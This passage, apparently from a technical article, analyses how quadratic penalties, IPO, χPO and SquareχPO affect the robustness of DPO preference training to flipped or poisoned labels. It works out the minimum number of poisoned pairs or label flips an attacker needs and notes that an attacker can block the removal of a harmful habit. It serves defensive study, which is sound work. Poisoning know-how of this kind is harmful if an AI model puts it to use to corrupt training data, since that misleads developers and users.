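Σ z_i/(1 + e^(z_i)) = λ‖θ − θ_ref‖².

Each pair contributes at most ξ ≈ 0.278 to the left-hand side, and it reaches this maximum at a margin of about 1.28. A pair with a small margin contributes little because z_i is small, and one with a large margin contributes little because the policy already fits the label and the pair's gradient is close to zero. Holding the parameters at θ therefore takes at least λ‖θ − θ_ref‖²/ξ pairs.

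Nika and colleagues' theorem adds a tolerance and accounts for existing data. The attacker must add at least

2⌈(λ/2ξ)(‖θ† − θ_ref‖ − √ε′)²⌉ − n

pairs. Here θ† is the attacker's target, √ε′ is how far from it the trained parameters may end, and n is the number of pairs already in the dataset. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The tolerance reduces the distance because the attacker can aim for the acceptable point closest to the reference. The theorem subtracts n because, in the attacker's best case, every existing pair already helps.

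With no existing pairs, Nika and colleagues construct a dataset that matches this minimum, so the bound is tight for an attacker who writes the whole dataset. With existing data, the lower bound may be far below what the attack actually requires, because the attacker usually has to counteract the honest pairs.

The original theorem measures success by the distance between policies and uses a constant to convert that distance into √ε′. The proof takes the smallest value of this constant over all possible parameters, which can be arbitrarily close to zero because nearly deterministic policies barely change as their parameters grow. The conversion therefore requires the parameters to be restricted to a bounded region. The bound itself holds when the target and tolerance are stated in terms of parameters.

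### Converting λ, with a worked example

The formula uses the λ for the summed loss, which is 160 for the SHP settings. Multiplying an objective by N doesn't change where its minimum is, so a penalty weight of λ with the average loss is equivalent to Nλ with the summed loss.

Suppose the target is 20 from the reference and the attacker will accept any result within 1 of it. Then

(160/0.557) · (20 − 1)² ≈ 103,712 after rounding up,

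and doubling gives 207,424. Subtracting the 160,000 existing pairs leaves at least 47,424 pairs to add. Without the conversion, the formula would give 2 − 160,000, which is no guarantee at all.

The bound is vacuous when λ(‖θ† − θ_ref‖ − √ε′)²/ξ is no more than n, because it then shows only that the attacker must add at least zero pairs. In this example, that happens when λ on the average loss is below about 0.00077, so the experiments' value of 0.001 is only just large enough. Nika and colleagues argue that the condition for a non-vacuous bound is not restrictive in practice, because attackers' targets are often far from the reference. But a vacuous bound doesn't show that an attack needs few added pairs, since it ignores the resistance of the existing pairs.

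If the developer fixes λ on the summed loss, the penalty weakens relative to the data as the dataset grows, so an attacker can weaken it by adding pairs. A λ of 160, for example, is equivalent to only 0.0001 on the average loss once the dataset reaches 1.6 million pairs. If the developer fixes λ on the average loss instead, the equivalent λ on the summed loss grows with every added pair.

### A limit on every attack

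Fixing λ on the average loss leads to a stronger guarantee, which follows from Nika and colleagues' argument although they don't state it. Dividing the balance condition by the number of pairs gives

average of z_i/(1 + e^(z_i)) = λ‖θ − θ_ref‖².

The left-hand side can't exceed 0.278, whatever the pairs or their labels. So regularised DPO with a log-linear policy always has its solution within

√(0.278/λ)

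of the reference. For λ = 0.001, that distance is 16.7. No number of added pairs can push the solution further, and neither can any number of flips. The limit doesn't depend on β, the number of pairs or the curvature of the data. The target in the SHP attack was about 20 from the reference, so with this penalty no dataset could have made it the solution.

Nika and colleagues leave attacks that flip existing labels to future work. Such an attacker has fewer options, because the feature differences are already fixed. To make θ† the solution, the flips must cancel both the clean gradient at θ† and the penalty's gradient, which is λN(θ† − θ_ref) when the loss is summed over pairs. If the target lies directly opposite θ*, as in the SHP attack, the clean gradient can't offset any of the penalty's gradient. Each flip cancels at most 2β, so the attack needs at least λN‖θ† − θ_ref‖/(2β) flips. With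 the SHP settings, a target at distance 10 from the reference would take at least 800 flips, or 0.5% of the pairs. The true number is probably much higher, since few pairs have feature differences of the maximum length and the attacker must also overcome the clean gradient.

None of these results protects against an attacker who wants the model to stay close to the reference. If preference training is meant to remove a harmful habit, an attacker can succeed by preventing the model from learning, and the penalty helps the attacker by pulling the model toward the reference. In Nika and colleagues' bound, the minimum attack cost falls to zero as the target approaches θ_ref.

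The limit of 16.7 also applies when every label is correct. On SHP, θ* is about 20.2 from the reference, so at λ = 0.001 the penalised solution must be at least 3.4 from θ*.

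## Working out the bias the penalty adds

The penalised SHP solution is at least 3.4 from θ*, but this total distance doesn't show which preferences the penalty weakens or whether it also undoes some of the damage from wrong labels. Both depend on the curvature in each direction and on the direction in which the wrong labels shift the solution.

### The error in one direction

Take one principal direction of the Hessian, and approximate the clean loss along it by (h/2)(θ − θ*)², where h is the second derivative. Flipped labels add a constant slope a, the component of their average gradient shift along this direction. The penalty adds the slope λ(θ − θ_ref). Training settles where the three slopes cancel:

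h(θ − θ*) + a + λ(θ − θ_ref) = 0.

Let d = θ* − θ_ref be the distance that clean training moves the policy. Then θ − θ_ref = (θ − θ*) + d, and solving for the error gives

θ − θ* = −(a + λd)/(h + λ).

The logistic loss is not quadratic, but the formula becomes exact if h is the average second derivative between θ* and the penalised solution.

When every label is correct, a is zero and the error is −λd/(h + λ). The policy then moves from the reference by

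θ − θ_ref = d · h/(h + λ),

so the penalty multiplies the clean movement by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.001, the policy keeps 99% of its movement where h is 0.1, 50% where h is 0.001 and 9% where h is 0.0001. On SHP, the smallest second derivative can't exceed about 0.0020, so in at least one direction the policy keeps no more than two thirds of what clean data taught it.

Princeton University's *DL lecture3 regularization I* derives the same rescaling for weight decay, which is a quadratic penalty with the reference at zero. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the equivalent result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a quadratic penalty. The coefficients shrink most in the directions where the data vary least.

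For preference data, those are often the directions of rare preferences. Suppose the two answers in a pair differ in one feature, such as whether the answer cites a source, and 90% of clean labels favour the answer that has it. Let β = 1, θ_ref = 0 and the feature difference be 1. The slope of the clean loss is σ(θ) − 0.9, so θ* = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. If the reference gives the two answers even odds, the trained policy's probability of choosing the answer that has the feature is σ(θ), which is 90% at θ*.

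If every pair in the dataset differs in this feature, a penalty of 0.001 lowers θ only to 2.17. If only one pair in 1,000 differs in it, and no other feature overlaps with it, the slope from the data is 1,000 times smaller but the slope from the penalty is unchanged, so the effective penalty is 1. θ then settles at 0.32, and the policy chooses the preferred answer only 58% of the time. In a dataset the size of SHP, this would happen even though 160 pairs differ in the feature.

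Such a change barely affects the training loss. The error raises the clean loss by ½h · λ²d²/(h + λ)², which is largest when h = λ and never exceeds λd²/8. In very flat directions, the penalty removes almost all of the policy's movement, but the average loss barely rises because few training pairs depend on those directions. A developer who checks only the average loss could therefore miss the bias, but users who often ask about the rare topic would notice it.

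### How the direction of the flips matters

Choose the sign of the parameter so that d is positive. A positive a then pushes the policy back towards the reference, and the size of the error is a weighted average:

(a + λd)/(h + λ) = [h · (a/h) + λ · d]/(h + λ).

Without a penalty the error is a/h, and as λ grows it moves steadily towards d, the error of the untrained reference. The worst-case bound has the same form, but the radius R replaces d and the largest possible gradient error replaces a, so the bound doesn't depend on the direction in which the flips push.

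If a/h is less than d, the flips have pulled the policy only part of the way back to the reference. The penalty pulls in the same direction, so it makes the error larger at every λ.

If a/h is greater than d, the flips have pushed the policy past the reference, and it favours the answers that clean data would have taught it to avoid. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, so the error falls as λ grows. But the error never falls below d, which is what it would have been without any training.

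A negative a exaggerates the clean preference by pushing the policy beyond θ*. The penalty opposes the flips directly, and the error is zero when

λ = |a|/d.

This value is exact for any shape of loss, because the slope of the clean loss is zero at θ* and the other two slopes cancel there. A stronger penalty leaves the policy short of θ*.

The one-feature example can show all three. If a fraction q of the observed labels favours the answer with the feature, penalised training settles where

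σ(θ) + λθ = q.

The clean q is 0.9, so a = 0.9 − q. An adversary can lower q to 0.8 by flipping a tenth of the pairs, all from those that favour the feature. Without a penalty, θ then falls from 2.20 to 1.39, an error of 0.81. A penalty of 0.01 raises the error to 0.89.

Lowering q to 20% requires flipping the labels on 70% of the pairs, which moves θ to −1.39, an error of 3.58. Setting λ = 0.1 reduces the error to 3.09, but no penalty, however strong, can reduce it below 2.197.

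Flips can also raise q if they remove honest disagreement. Suppose someone flips seven in ten of the labels that disagree with the majority, so that 97% of labels now favour the feature. Unpenalised training then gives θ = 3.48, which is 1.28 too high. Here a is −0.07, and a penalty of 0.07/2.197, or about 0.032, returns θ to 2.197. If all the dissenting labels are flipped, the unpenalised loss has no minimum, but a penalty of 0.1/2.197, or about 0.046, still recovers θ* exactly.

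The table gives the distance from θ* for several penalties.

| Labels favouring the feature | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.032 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 90% (clean) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.36 | 3.09 |

A defender sees only the observed labels and can't tell which row applies. Labels that favour the feature 80% of the time might be clean, or they might have favoured it 90% or 70% of the time before some were changed. The λ that removes the error at 97% adds an error of 0.50 when the labels are clean.

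To push a policy past the reference, an adversary needs to flip 70% of only the pairs that differ in the feature. If those pairs are 1% of a dataset of 160,000, that is 1,120 flips. In that case, a penalty of 0.001 on the full loss has the same effect on this feature as 0.1 in the table.

The penalty is most useful in directions where clean training would have left the policy at the reference, so that d is zero. The error is then −a/(h + λ), and a stronger penalty reduces it towards zero without adding bias. This is the case when an adversary teaches the policy a preference on which the clean data are neutral.

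### Several directions at once

In a policy with many parameters, the same formula applies to each principal direction separately. An attack may exaggerate the clean preference in one direction while partly reversing it in another. One value of λ can remove the whole error only if the flipped labels push the policy directly away from the reference along the line through θ*.

A moderate penalty can still reduce the total error. Suppose clean training moves the policy by 1 in each of two directions, a steep one with a second derivative of 0.1 and a flat one with a second derivative of 0.001. The flips add a slope of 0.01 in the steep direction, which causes an error of 0.1, and a slope of −0.002 in the flat direction, which causes an error of 2. A penalty of 0.002 removes the flat-direction error and raises the steep-direction error to 0.12. The distance from θ* falls from about 2.0 to 0.12.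 A very large penalty would return the policy to the reference, at a distance of 1.41.

Random flips are less favourable to the penalty. At the reference, the clean loss has slope −½βv̄, where v̄ is the average feature difference. In the quadratic approximation this slope equals −hd in each direction. Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels at random adds ρβv̄ on average, so

a = 2ρhd.

The error without a penalty is therefore 2ρd in every direction, and for any ρ below one half the flips pull the policy only part of the way back. The penalty then increases the average error in every direction. It can reduce only the chance variation that random flipping causes around that average.

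The targeted attack on SHP is different because its target and θ* are on opposite sides of the reference. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought the attacked policy closer to the clean one.

### Errors that average out

Statisticians originally used the quadratic penalty against noise that has no preferred direction. Suppose a is random, with mean zero and variance s². The squared error is then, on average,

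(s² + λ²d²)/(h + λ)².

The s² part is the variance, or how much the solution varies from one random draw of labels to the next. The λ²d² part is the squared regularisation bias. Increasing λ reduces the variance and increases the bias. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that ridge regression has no bias and the most variance when λ = 0, and only bias when λ is infinite.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λd²h = s², so the best penalty is

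λ = s²/(hd²).

The best penalty is stronger when there is more noise, and weaker when the curvature or the clean movement is greater. If V = s²/h² is the average squared error without a penalty, the best penalty reduces it to Vd²/(V + d²). This is smaller than both V and d², the squared error of the reference. So a penalty of the right size beats both ordinary training and no training when the noise has zero mean, unlike the flips in the 80% and 20% rows of the table.

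For example, let h = 0.1, d = 1 and s = 0.05. The average squared error is 0.25 without a penalty and 0.20 at the best λ, which is 0.025. The error returns to 0.25 when λ reaches about 0.067, and any stronger penalty makes it larger than it would be with no penalty.

A small enough penalty always helps against such noise, because near λ = 0 the variance falls in proportion to λ while the squared bias grows only in proportion to λ². Hoerl and Kennard (1970) introduced the method in *Ridge Regression* for regressions with highly correlated input variables. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) summarises their existence theorem, which shows that some λ above zero always gives a lower mean squared error than the unpenalised fit, despite the added bias. This is consistent with the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which ordinary least squares has the lowest variance of any unbiased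 linear estimator. A biased estimator can still have a lower mean squared error, as *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) points out.

The gain can be large when data are scarce. Hastie simulated a regression with 54 coefficients and only 100 observations. The unpenalised estimates were unbiased but varied greatly, while the ridge estimates at the best λ were much closer to the true coefficients and predicted better. He notes that the gain is greatest when there are many coefficients relative to the number of observations or the signal is weak.

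SHP has 160,000 pairs for 384 parameters, so this kind of noise calls for only a tiny penalty. Honest labels also vary by chance under the Bradley–Terry model. At the true parameters, the average slope along a direction has variance h/N, so the best penalty is

λ = 1/(Nd²),

where d is now the distance from the reference to the true parameters. With 160,000 pairs and a distance of 1, this is about 0.000006, or 160 times smaller than the λ of 0.001 in the SHP experiments. Random flipping adds chance variation of a similar size, which doesn't change the conclusion. A penalty of 0.001 would suit a dataset of about 1,000 pairs.

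Hastie also interprets the penalty as a Bayesian prior on how far the parameters lie from their starting point. For DPO's summed loss, the penalty strength is one over the prior variance. The SHP setting, 160 on that scale, means expecting each parameter to move by about 0.08 and the whole vector by about 1.5. Training on clean labels moved the vector by about 20. Ordinary label noise can't justify so strong a penalty on a dataset of this size, so the argument for it depends on label flips that push the parameters in a consistent and harmful direction.

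### Penalising distance from initialisation in neural networks

The idea of using this penalty against wrong labels is older than DPO. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, studied image classifiers and penalised the squared distance between a network's parameters and their random initial values. They presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. They minimised

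½ · (sum of squared prediction errors) + (λ²/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖²,

so their λ is the square root of a penalty strength on the summed loss.

Their theory covers very wide networks. As a network gets wider, each parameter needs to move less during training, and the network's output becomes almost a linear function of that movement. The features in this linear function are the gradients of the output at initialisation. The inner product of two inputs' gradients measures how similar the network treats them as being, and is called the neural tangent kernel. Hu and colleagues proved that gradient descent with the distance penalty then arrives at kernel ridge regression:

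f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λ²I)⁻¹ỹ,

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k(x, X) holds those between x and the training inputs, and ỹ is the list of observed labels. Without the penalty, the λ²I term disappears and the network fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones.

For two classes and labels that flip at random with probability p, they bound the classification error on clean data by two main terms:

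((λ + O(1))/2) · √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + (1/(1 − 2p)) · O(√p/λ),

plus terms that vanish as the number of examples n grows. The notation O(·) hides constant factors, and y is the list of clean labels. The left-hand term is the cost of regularisation bias, and it rises with λ. It is small when similar inputs tend to have the same clean label. The right-hand term is the cost of fitting wrong labels, and it falls as λ rises.

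The bias term comes from the shrinkage formula. Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue m, the penalty removes a fraction λ²/(m + λ²) of the clean signal. Since (m + λ²)² is at least 4mλ², this fraction is at most λ/(2√m), and combining all the directions gives the factor λ/2 in the bound. The same inequality limits the rise in DPO's clean loss to λd²/8.

Hu and colleagues make both terms vanish by letting λ grow slowly with n, provided that yᵀK⁻¹y grows much more slowly than n. When the loss is averaged over the dataset, this corresponds to a penalty that weakens as the dataset grows, as the optimal ridge penalty does.

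They tested the distance penalty on two tasks with randomly flipped labels. A wide two-layer network classified handwritten digits as fives or eights, and an 11-layer convolutional network classified photographs as aeroplanes or cars. In both tasks, the penalty gave a lower test error than plain training and did about as well as early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the wrong labels.

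The same paper has stronger results for another method, which adds a trainable auxiliary variable to the network's output for each training example. The variable can absorb a wrong label during training and is then discarded. In the linear approximation, this method and the distance penalty give identical parameters at every step, but they differed somewhat on the aeroplane and car task. Of the two methods, the paper reports accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, only for the auxiliary-variable method. With 60% of labels wrong, it reached about 84%, compared with 79% for early stopping. Those figures are not evidence for the distance penalty, especially since Hu and colleagues think the network in that test was probably outside the range of their theory.

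In *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found that combining learning-rate decay, data augmentation and weight averaging could rival specialised methods on images. They did not test the distance penalty.

Preference training with DPO differs from the setting of Hu and colleagues. It uses a logistic loss and starts from a trained model, and its wrong labels may come from an adversary, whereas their bound assumes random flips. Their bound also measures only whether the sign of the output is correct, so uniform shrinkage is harmless. In the proof, they replace the clean labels of ±1 with ±(1 − 2p), which have the same signs.

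### Random flips shorten the solution

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, explain when random flips affect only the length of a solution. They study classifiers that are linear in fixed features, which includes log-linear DPO. Each label flips with the same probability ρ, which multiplies the average feature difference v̄ by 1 − 2ρ.

A strong quadratic penalty makes the solution depend almost entirely on v̄. It keeps every margin close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line:

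−log σ(z) ≈ log 2 − z/2.

Minimising this line plus the penalty gives

θ − θ_ref ≈ (β/2λ) · v̄.

With 30% random flips, the policy moves 40% as far in the same direction. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the solution's direction approaches that of v̄ for any convex, decreasing, twice-differentiable loss that approaches zero at large margins. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

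Without the penalty, random flips can change the direction as well. Van Rooyen and colleagues use an example from Long and Servedio. In terms of preferences, a quarter of the pairs have the feature difference (1, 0), a quarter have (γ, 5γ) and half have (γ, −γ), where γ is small. Each difference is the features of the answer the clean labels favour minus those of the other answer. Training on clean labels eventually ranks every pair correctly, but with any rate of random flips, the minimum of the logistic loss ranks half of the pairs wrongly.

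This happens because the flips stop the margin on the (1, 0) pairs from growing, which also limits the first parameter and leaves the margins on the other pairs too small. Raising the second parameter helps the (γ, 5γ) pairs so much that it lowers the overall loss, even though it reverses the ranking of the (γ, −γ) pairs. The average feature difference is (¼ + ¾γ, ¾γ), which gives the (γ, −γ) pairs a margin of γ/4 and ranks all three groups correctly. A strong enough penalty would therefore fix the problem.

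In a version with γ = ½, van Rooyen and colleagues used almost no penalty and trained classifiers on 800 examples with 30% of the labels flipped. Classifiers trained with the hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines, misclassified 38% of test examples on average. Those trained with a straight-line loss, which gives the same direction as a very strong penalty, misclassified none.

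The required penalty strength is a serious limitation. For the hinge loss, the equivalence is exact once λ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector. With β = 1 and feature differences of length up to 2, this threshold is 4, which is 4,000 times the SHP setting. For DPO, a λ of 4 would keep the policy within about 0.25 of the reference, so it would learn very little.

Random label flips do little to change the direction of the penalised solution, but the penalty may turn that direction away from θ* even with clean labels. Ordinary training divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, whereas a very strong penalty divides it by roughly the same number in every direction. The penalised solution therefore leans towards the directions that the data cover well.

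The squared loss avoids part of this trade-off. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that randomly flipping labels only rescales its solution, at any λ including zero. DPO's logistic loss behaves similarly while the margins are small, so a moderate penalty may keep the solution's direction mostly unchanged, although the theorem guarantees this only in the limit of a large penalty.

### When only the ranking matters

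Shortening the solution multiplies every learned score by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a reward rank-preserving if it puts every pair of answers in the same order as the true reward. They show that training against any such reward produces a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability and the answers are not all equally good. The same holds for DPO if its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is rank-preserving.

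So a developer who uses the implicit reward only to sort candidate answers is unaffected by a uniform shortening. For a policy that generates answers, the result guarantees some improvement but not how much. In the one-feature example, clean training raises the chance of the better answer from 50% to 90%. If the solution keeps only 40% of its length, the chance rises to 71%, which is about half the improvement.

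The length of the update matters even more when the reference model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. Suppose it gives the worse of two answers twice the probability of the better one, and clean training shifts the log-odds by 1 towards the better answer. The policy then gives the better answer 58% of the time. With 40% of that shift, it does so only 43% of the time, so the worse answer is still more likely. The implicit reward ranks the answers correctly in both cases, but the policy's probabilities also depend on those of the reference model. A developer who trains a model to drop a harmful habit therefore needs the full-length update, or has to restore its length afterwards by scaling up θ − θ_ref.

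The penalty can also change the ranking, because it shrinks some directions more than others. Suppose one answer scores 0.5 higher than another because it gains 1.5 from a direction where h = 0.001 and loses 1 from a direction where h = 0.1. With λ = 0.001, the gain shrinks to 0.75 but the loss only to 0.99, so the order reverses even though every label is correct. Rare preferences are the most likely to be outweighed in this way.

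When flips have reversed a preference, the penalty doesn't restore the correct order. At 20% agreement in the one-feature example, a penalty of 0.1 moves θ from −1.39 to −0.90, which raises the chance of the better answer from 20% to 29%. The policy still favours the worse answer. With only one feature, it would do so at any λ, because the penalty pulls θ towards the reference but never past it.

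## Choosing what to penalise: parameters, margins or probability ratios

A quadratic penalty on the parameters adds the same curvature in every direction, regardless of how well the data cover that direction, so it weakens some learned preferences more than others. The penalty can also be applied to the margins, to the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, or to a reward model's scores. Each option adds curvature in different directions and so causes a different bias.

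### Parameters: towards the reference or towards zero

Ordinary weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, so it pulls the parameters towards zero instead of towards θ_ref. It adds λ to the curvature in every direction, just as the reference-centred penalty does, so both give the same bound on the effect of flipped labels. Only the bias differs. Along a principal direction with second derivative h, the errors on clean labels are

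- centred on the reference: θ − θ* = −λ(θ* − θ_ref)/(h + λ)
- centred on zero: θ − θ* = −λθ*/(h + λ).

The bias from the reference-centred penalty depends on how far preference training would move the parameter, whereas the bias from weight decay depends on the parameter's whole size, including the part set by earlier training. Suppose earlier training left a parameter at 3 and clean preference training would move it to 3.2. If h and λ are both 0.001, the reference-centred penalty leaves it at 3.1 and weight decay leaves it at 1.6.

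The two penalties differ most in directions that no preference pair covers. The reference-centred penalty leaves such a parameter at 3, but weight decay shrinks it towards zero throughout training. At the SHP learning rate of 0.25, with λ = 0.001, only 37% of it remains after 4,000 steps. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes much smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and a decay of 0.01, 10,000 plain gradient steps shrink the parameter by only 0.01%. A reference-centred penalty of the same strength would be equally weak, so a λ that looks substantial may offer almost no protection in a short run.

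A developer whose software offers only weight decay can implement the reference-centred penalty by writing θ = θ_ref + δ and applying the decay to δ.

### Why the parameterisation matters

The effect of a penalty on parameters depends on how those parameters are scaled. Suppose a developer multiplies one feature by 10. Its weight can then be a tenth as large for the same effect, so unpenalised DPO has the same best policy as before. But the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight rises a hundredfold. If it was originally 0.001, a penalty of 0.001 preserved half of the clean movement before the change and preserves 99% after it.

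Many parameter settings of a neural network can give the same policy. For example, ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 doesn't change any answer's probability. But the rescaled network's parameters are far from the reference's, so the penalty is large.

A quadratic penalty on the trained parameters may not be quadratic in the model's weights, as happens with low-rank adapters. These freeze the original weights and add a trained matrix that is the product of two smaller ones. In the simplest case, the added weight is w = ab. For a given w, the smallest possible value of ½(a² + b²) is |w|, so weight decay on the two factors amounts to a penalty of λ|w|. This penalty pulls w toward zero with constant strength and adds no curvature away from zero. It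 also holds w at exactly zero if the slope of the data loss there is smaller than λ, so the adapter does not learn a faint preference at all.

Penalties on parameters also break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the derivation of DPO assumes an unconstrained policy. They trained policies over three possible answers with DPO and with RLHF under the true reward, and added the same squared penalty to both. The two policies matched without the penalty and grew further apart as it became stronger. Regularised DPO is therefore not equivalent to regularised RLHF, so a developer has to judge it by its own results.

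### Margins: IPO

A margin depends only on the answers' probabilities, so a penalty on it is unaffected by how the model stores its parameters. The simplest version adds (c/2)z² for each pair. In a log-linear policy, the average of this term is

(cβ²/2)(θ − θ_ref)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_ref),

where Σ is the feature covariance. The penalty adds curvature in proportion to coverage, and none where there are no pairs. While margins are small, the data's own curvature is β²Σ/4, so the penalty shortens the solution by the same factor, 0.25/(0.25 + c), in every direction. That preserves the order of the learned scores. It also means that thinly covered directions, where a few flips can move the policy furthest, get no special protection.

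*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) replaced the logistic loss itself with a squared loss on the margin, out of concern that DPO can ignore the reference policy. If every label for a pair agrees, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives the rejected answer zero probability however strong the KL penalty is. Labels often all agree when there are only a few per pair. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair.

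Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability that people prefer an answer to one drawn from the reference model, instead of maximising the Bradley–Terry reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as RLHF with a different reward. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without limit and override the KL penalty. The coefficient τ sets the strength of that penalty.

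IPO has no β in its margin, so z below is the margin with β = 1. Each labelled pair counts once as a win, with target 1/τ, and once in reverse as a loss, with target 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(z − 1/τ)² + z²] = (z − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

Training therefore pulls every margin towards 1/(2τ), from above and below. The second derivative of this loss is 2 at every margin, while the logistic loss has a second derivative of at most 0.25, which approaches zero as the margin grows. For a log-linear policy, the Hessian is 2Σ everywhere. With the SHP features, its smallest eigenvalue is at most about 0.021, but this limit does not shrink as the radius grows. The corresponding limit for DPO was 4 × 10⁻²⁰ at a radius of 20.

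The effect of random flips follows directly. If each label flips with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)(z − 1/(2τ))² + ε(−z − 1/(2τ))².

Expanding both squares gives z² − 2z(1 − 2ε)/(2τ) plus a constant, and completing the square gives

(z − (1 − 2ε)/(2τ))² + a constant.

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the target margin shrinks to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), and the curvature stays at 2. With τ = 0.1, flipping 30% of labels lowers the target from 5 to 2. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the better one ends up with 88% of their combined probability instead of 99%.

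Targeted flips are a different matter. Flipping one label adds 2z/τ to that pair's loss, so at τ = 0.1 it pushes 20 times as hard as a flip in DPO with β = 1. The log-linear solution is

θ − θ_ref = (1/(2τ)) Σ⁻¹v̄,

where v̄ is the average feature difference under the observed labels. As in log-linear DPO, an attack acts only through v̄. Raising τ shrinks the attack and the honest lesson in the same proportion, as raising β does in unpenalised DPO. An adversary who reverses a preference in v̄ still reverses it in the policy, at any τ. Adding the reference-centred parameter penalty to IPO changes the balance between directions, and the result is exactly ridge regression, with shrinkage by h/(h + λ) at any margin.

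Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems without prompts, flipped labels or a language model. With three answers and one label for each pair, DPO converged on a single answer for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. In a problem with four answers and some circular preferences, DPO at τ = 0.1 chose an answer that won one comparison 99% of the time but lost two others. IPO at the same τ chose the answer that beat all the rest.

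The constant target also limits what IPO can correct. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's optimal log-ratio between two answers is the reference's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, IPO can correct the order of two answers only if the reference makes the worse one less than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the better one. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the limit falls to e² (about 7). Shrinking the margins can therefore leave the reference's worst errors uncorrected.

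### Probability ratios: χPO

A margin compares two answers, so it can stay the same while both become less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises this point against both DPO and IPO. If the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall to a hundredth of what they were, the margin doesn't change, but the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data.

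Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalise each answer's own ratio, u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Their method, χPO, combines the KL penalty with a chi-squared divergence, which is the average of ½(u − 1)² under the reference. In practice it changes one line of DPO. The logarithm in the margin becomes φ(u) = u + log u, so that

z = β[φ(u_w) − φ(u_l)],

with a limit on how large z can get.

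χPO adds curvature to the objective that the policy implicitly optimises. In KL divergence, the term for one answer is u log u, whose second derivative is 1/u. At a ratio of u = 100 it is 0.01, so the KL penalty weakens as an answer becomes far more likely than before. The chi-squared term has a second derivative of 1 at every ratio. But the training loss is still logistic in z and flattens at large margins, so χPO doesn't supply the constant curvature that limits how far flipped labels can move the parameters.

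Suppose flipped labels lead the model to assign a reward of 1 to a harmful answer and 0 to every other answer. The reference policy gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.01%, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives it a probability of 69% under the KL penalty alone, but 0.09% under χPO's combined penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the reference's can reach about e^(R_max/β) with KL but only about 1 + R_max/β with χPO. This limit also adds bias, because χPO keeps a rare answer rare even when it is the best one.

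Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for correctly labelled data. Let C be the average ratio π/π_ref under the policy the developer hopes to match, and E the squared error of the learned reward differences on answers drawn from the reference. Up to constants, the trained policy falls short in average reward by no more than

√(CE) + βC + E/β.

The middle term is the bias added by the penalty, and it grows with β. The last term comes from exploiting errors in the learned reward, and it shrinks as β grows. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding error can depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when they cover a good policy well.

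One experiment compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o to judge each summary against a baseline. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. χPO therefore tolerated long training and weak regularisation better than DPO, but the experiment didn't include label flips.

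### Square χPO: a bounded loss for corrupted and private labels

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) keeps χPO's margin but replaces the logistic loss with (σ(z) − y)², where z is the margin in favour of the answer listed first, and y is 1 if the label favours that answer and 0 otherwise. The squared error is in a probability, so no label can add more than 1 to the loss, whereas IPO squares an error in log-ratios, which has no upper limit.

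Bounding the loss limits the influence of labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At a margin of −5, the gradient in the margin is about 5% of its size at a margin of zero, whereas under the logistic loss it is twice its size at zero. However, the bounded loss is not convex. Its second derivative in the margin is 2σ(z)(1 − σ(z))²(3σ(z) − 1) for a preferred answer, which is negative when z is below −0.69. If an attack has driven a pair's margin far below zero, correct labels on that pair have little power to bring it back.

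The guarantee covers labels that are each replaced, with probability α, by a draw from an arbitrary distribution. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the shortfall in average reward is, up to constants, at most

κ[√(log(|Π|/ζ)/n) + √α], where κ = e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C.

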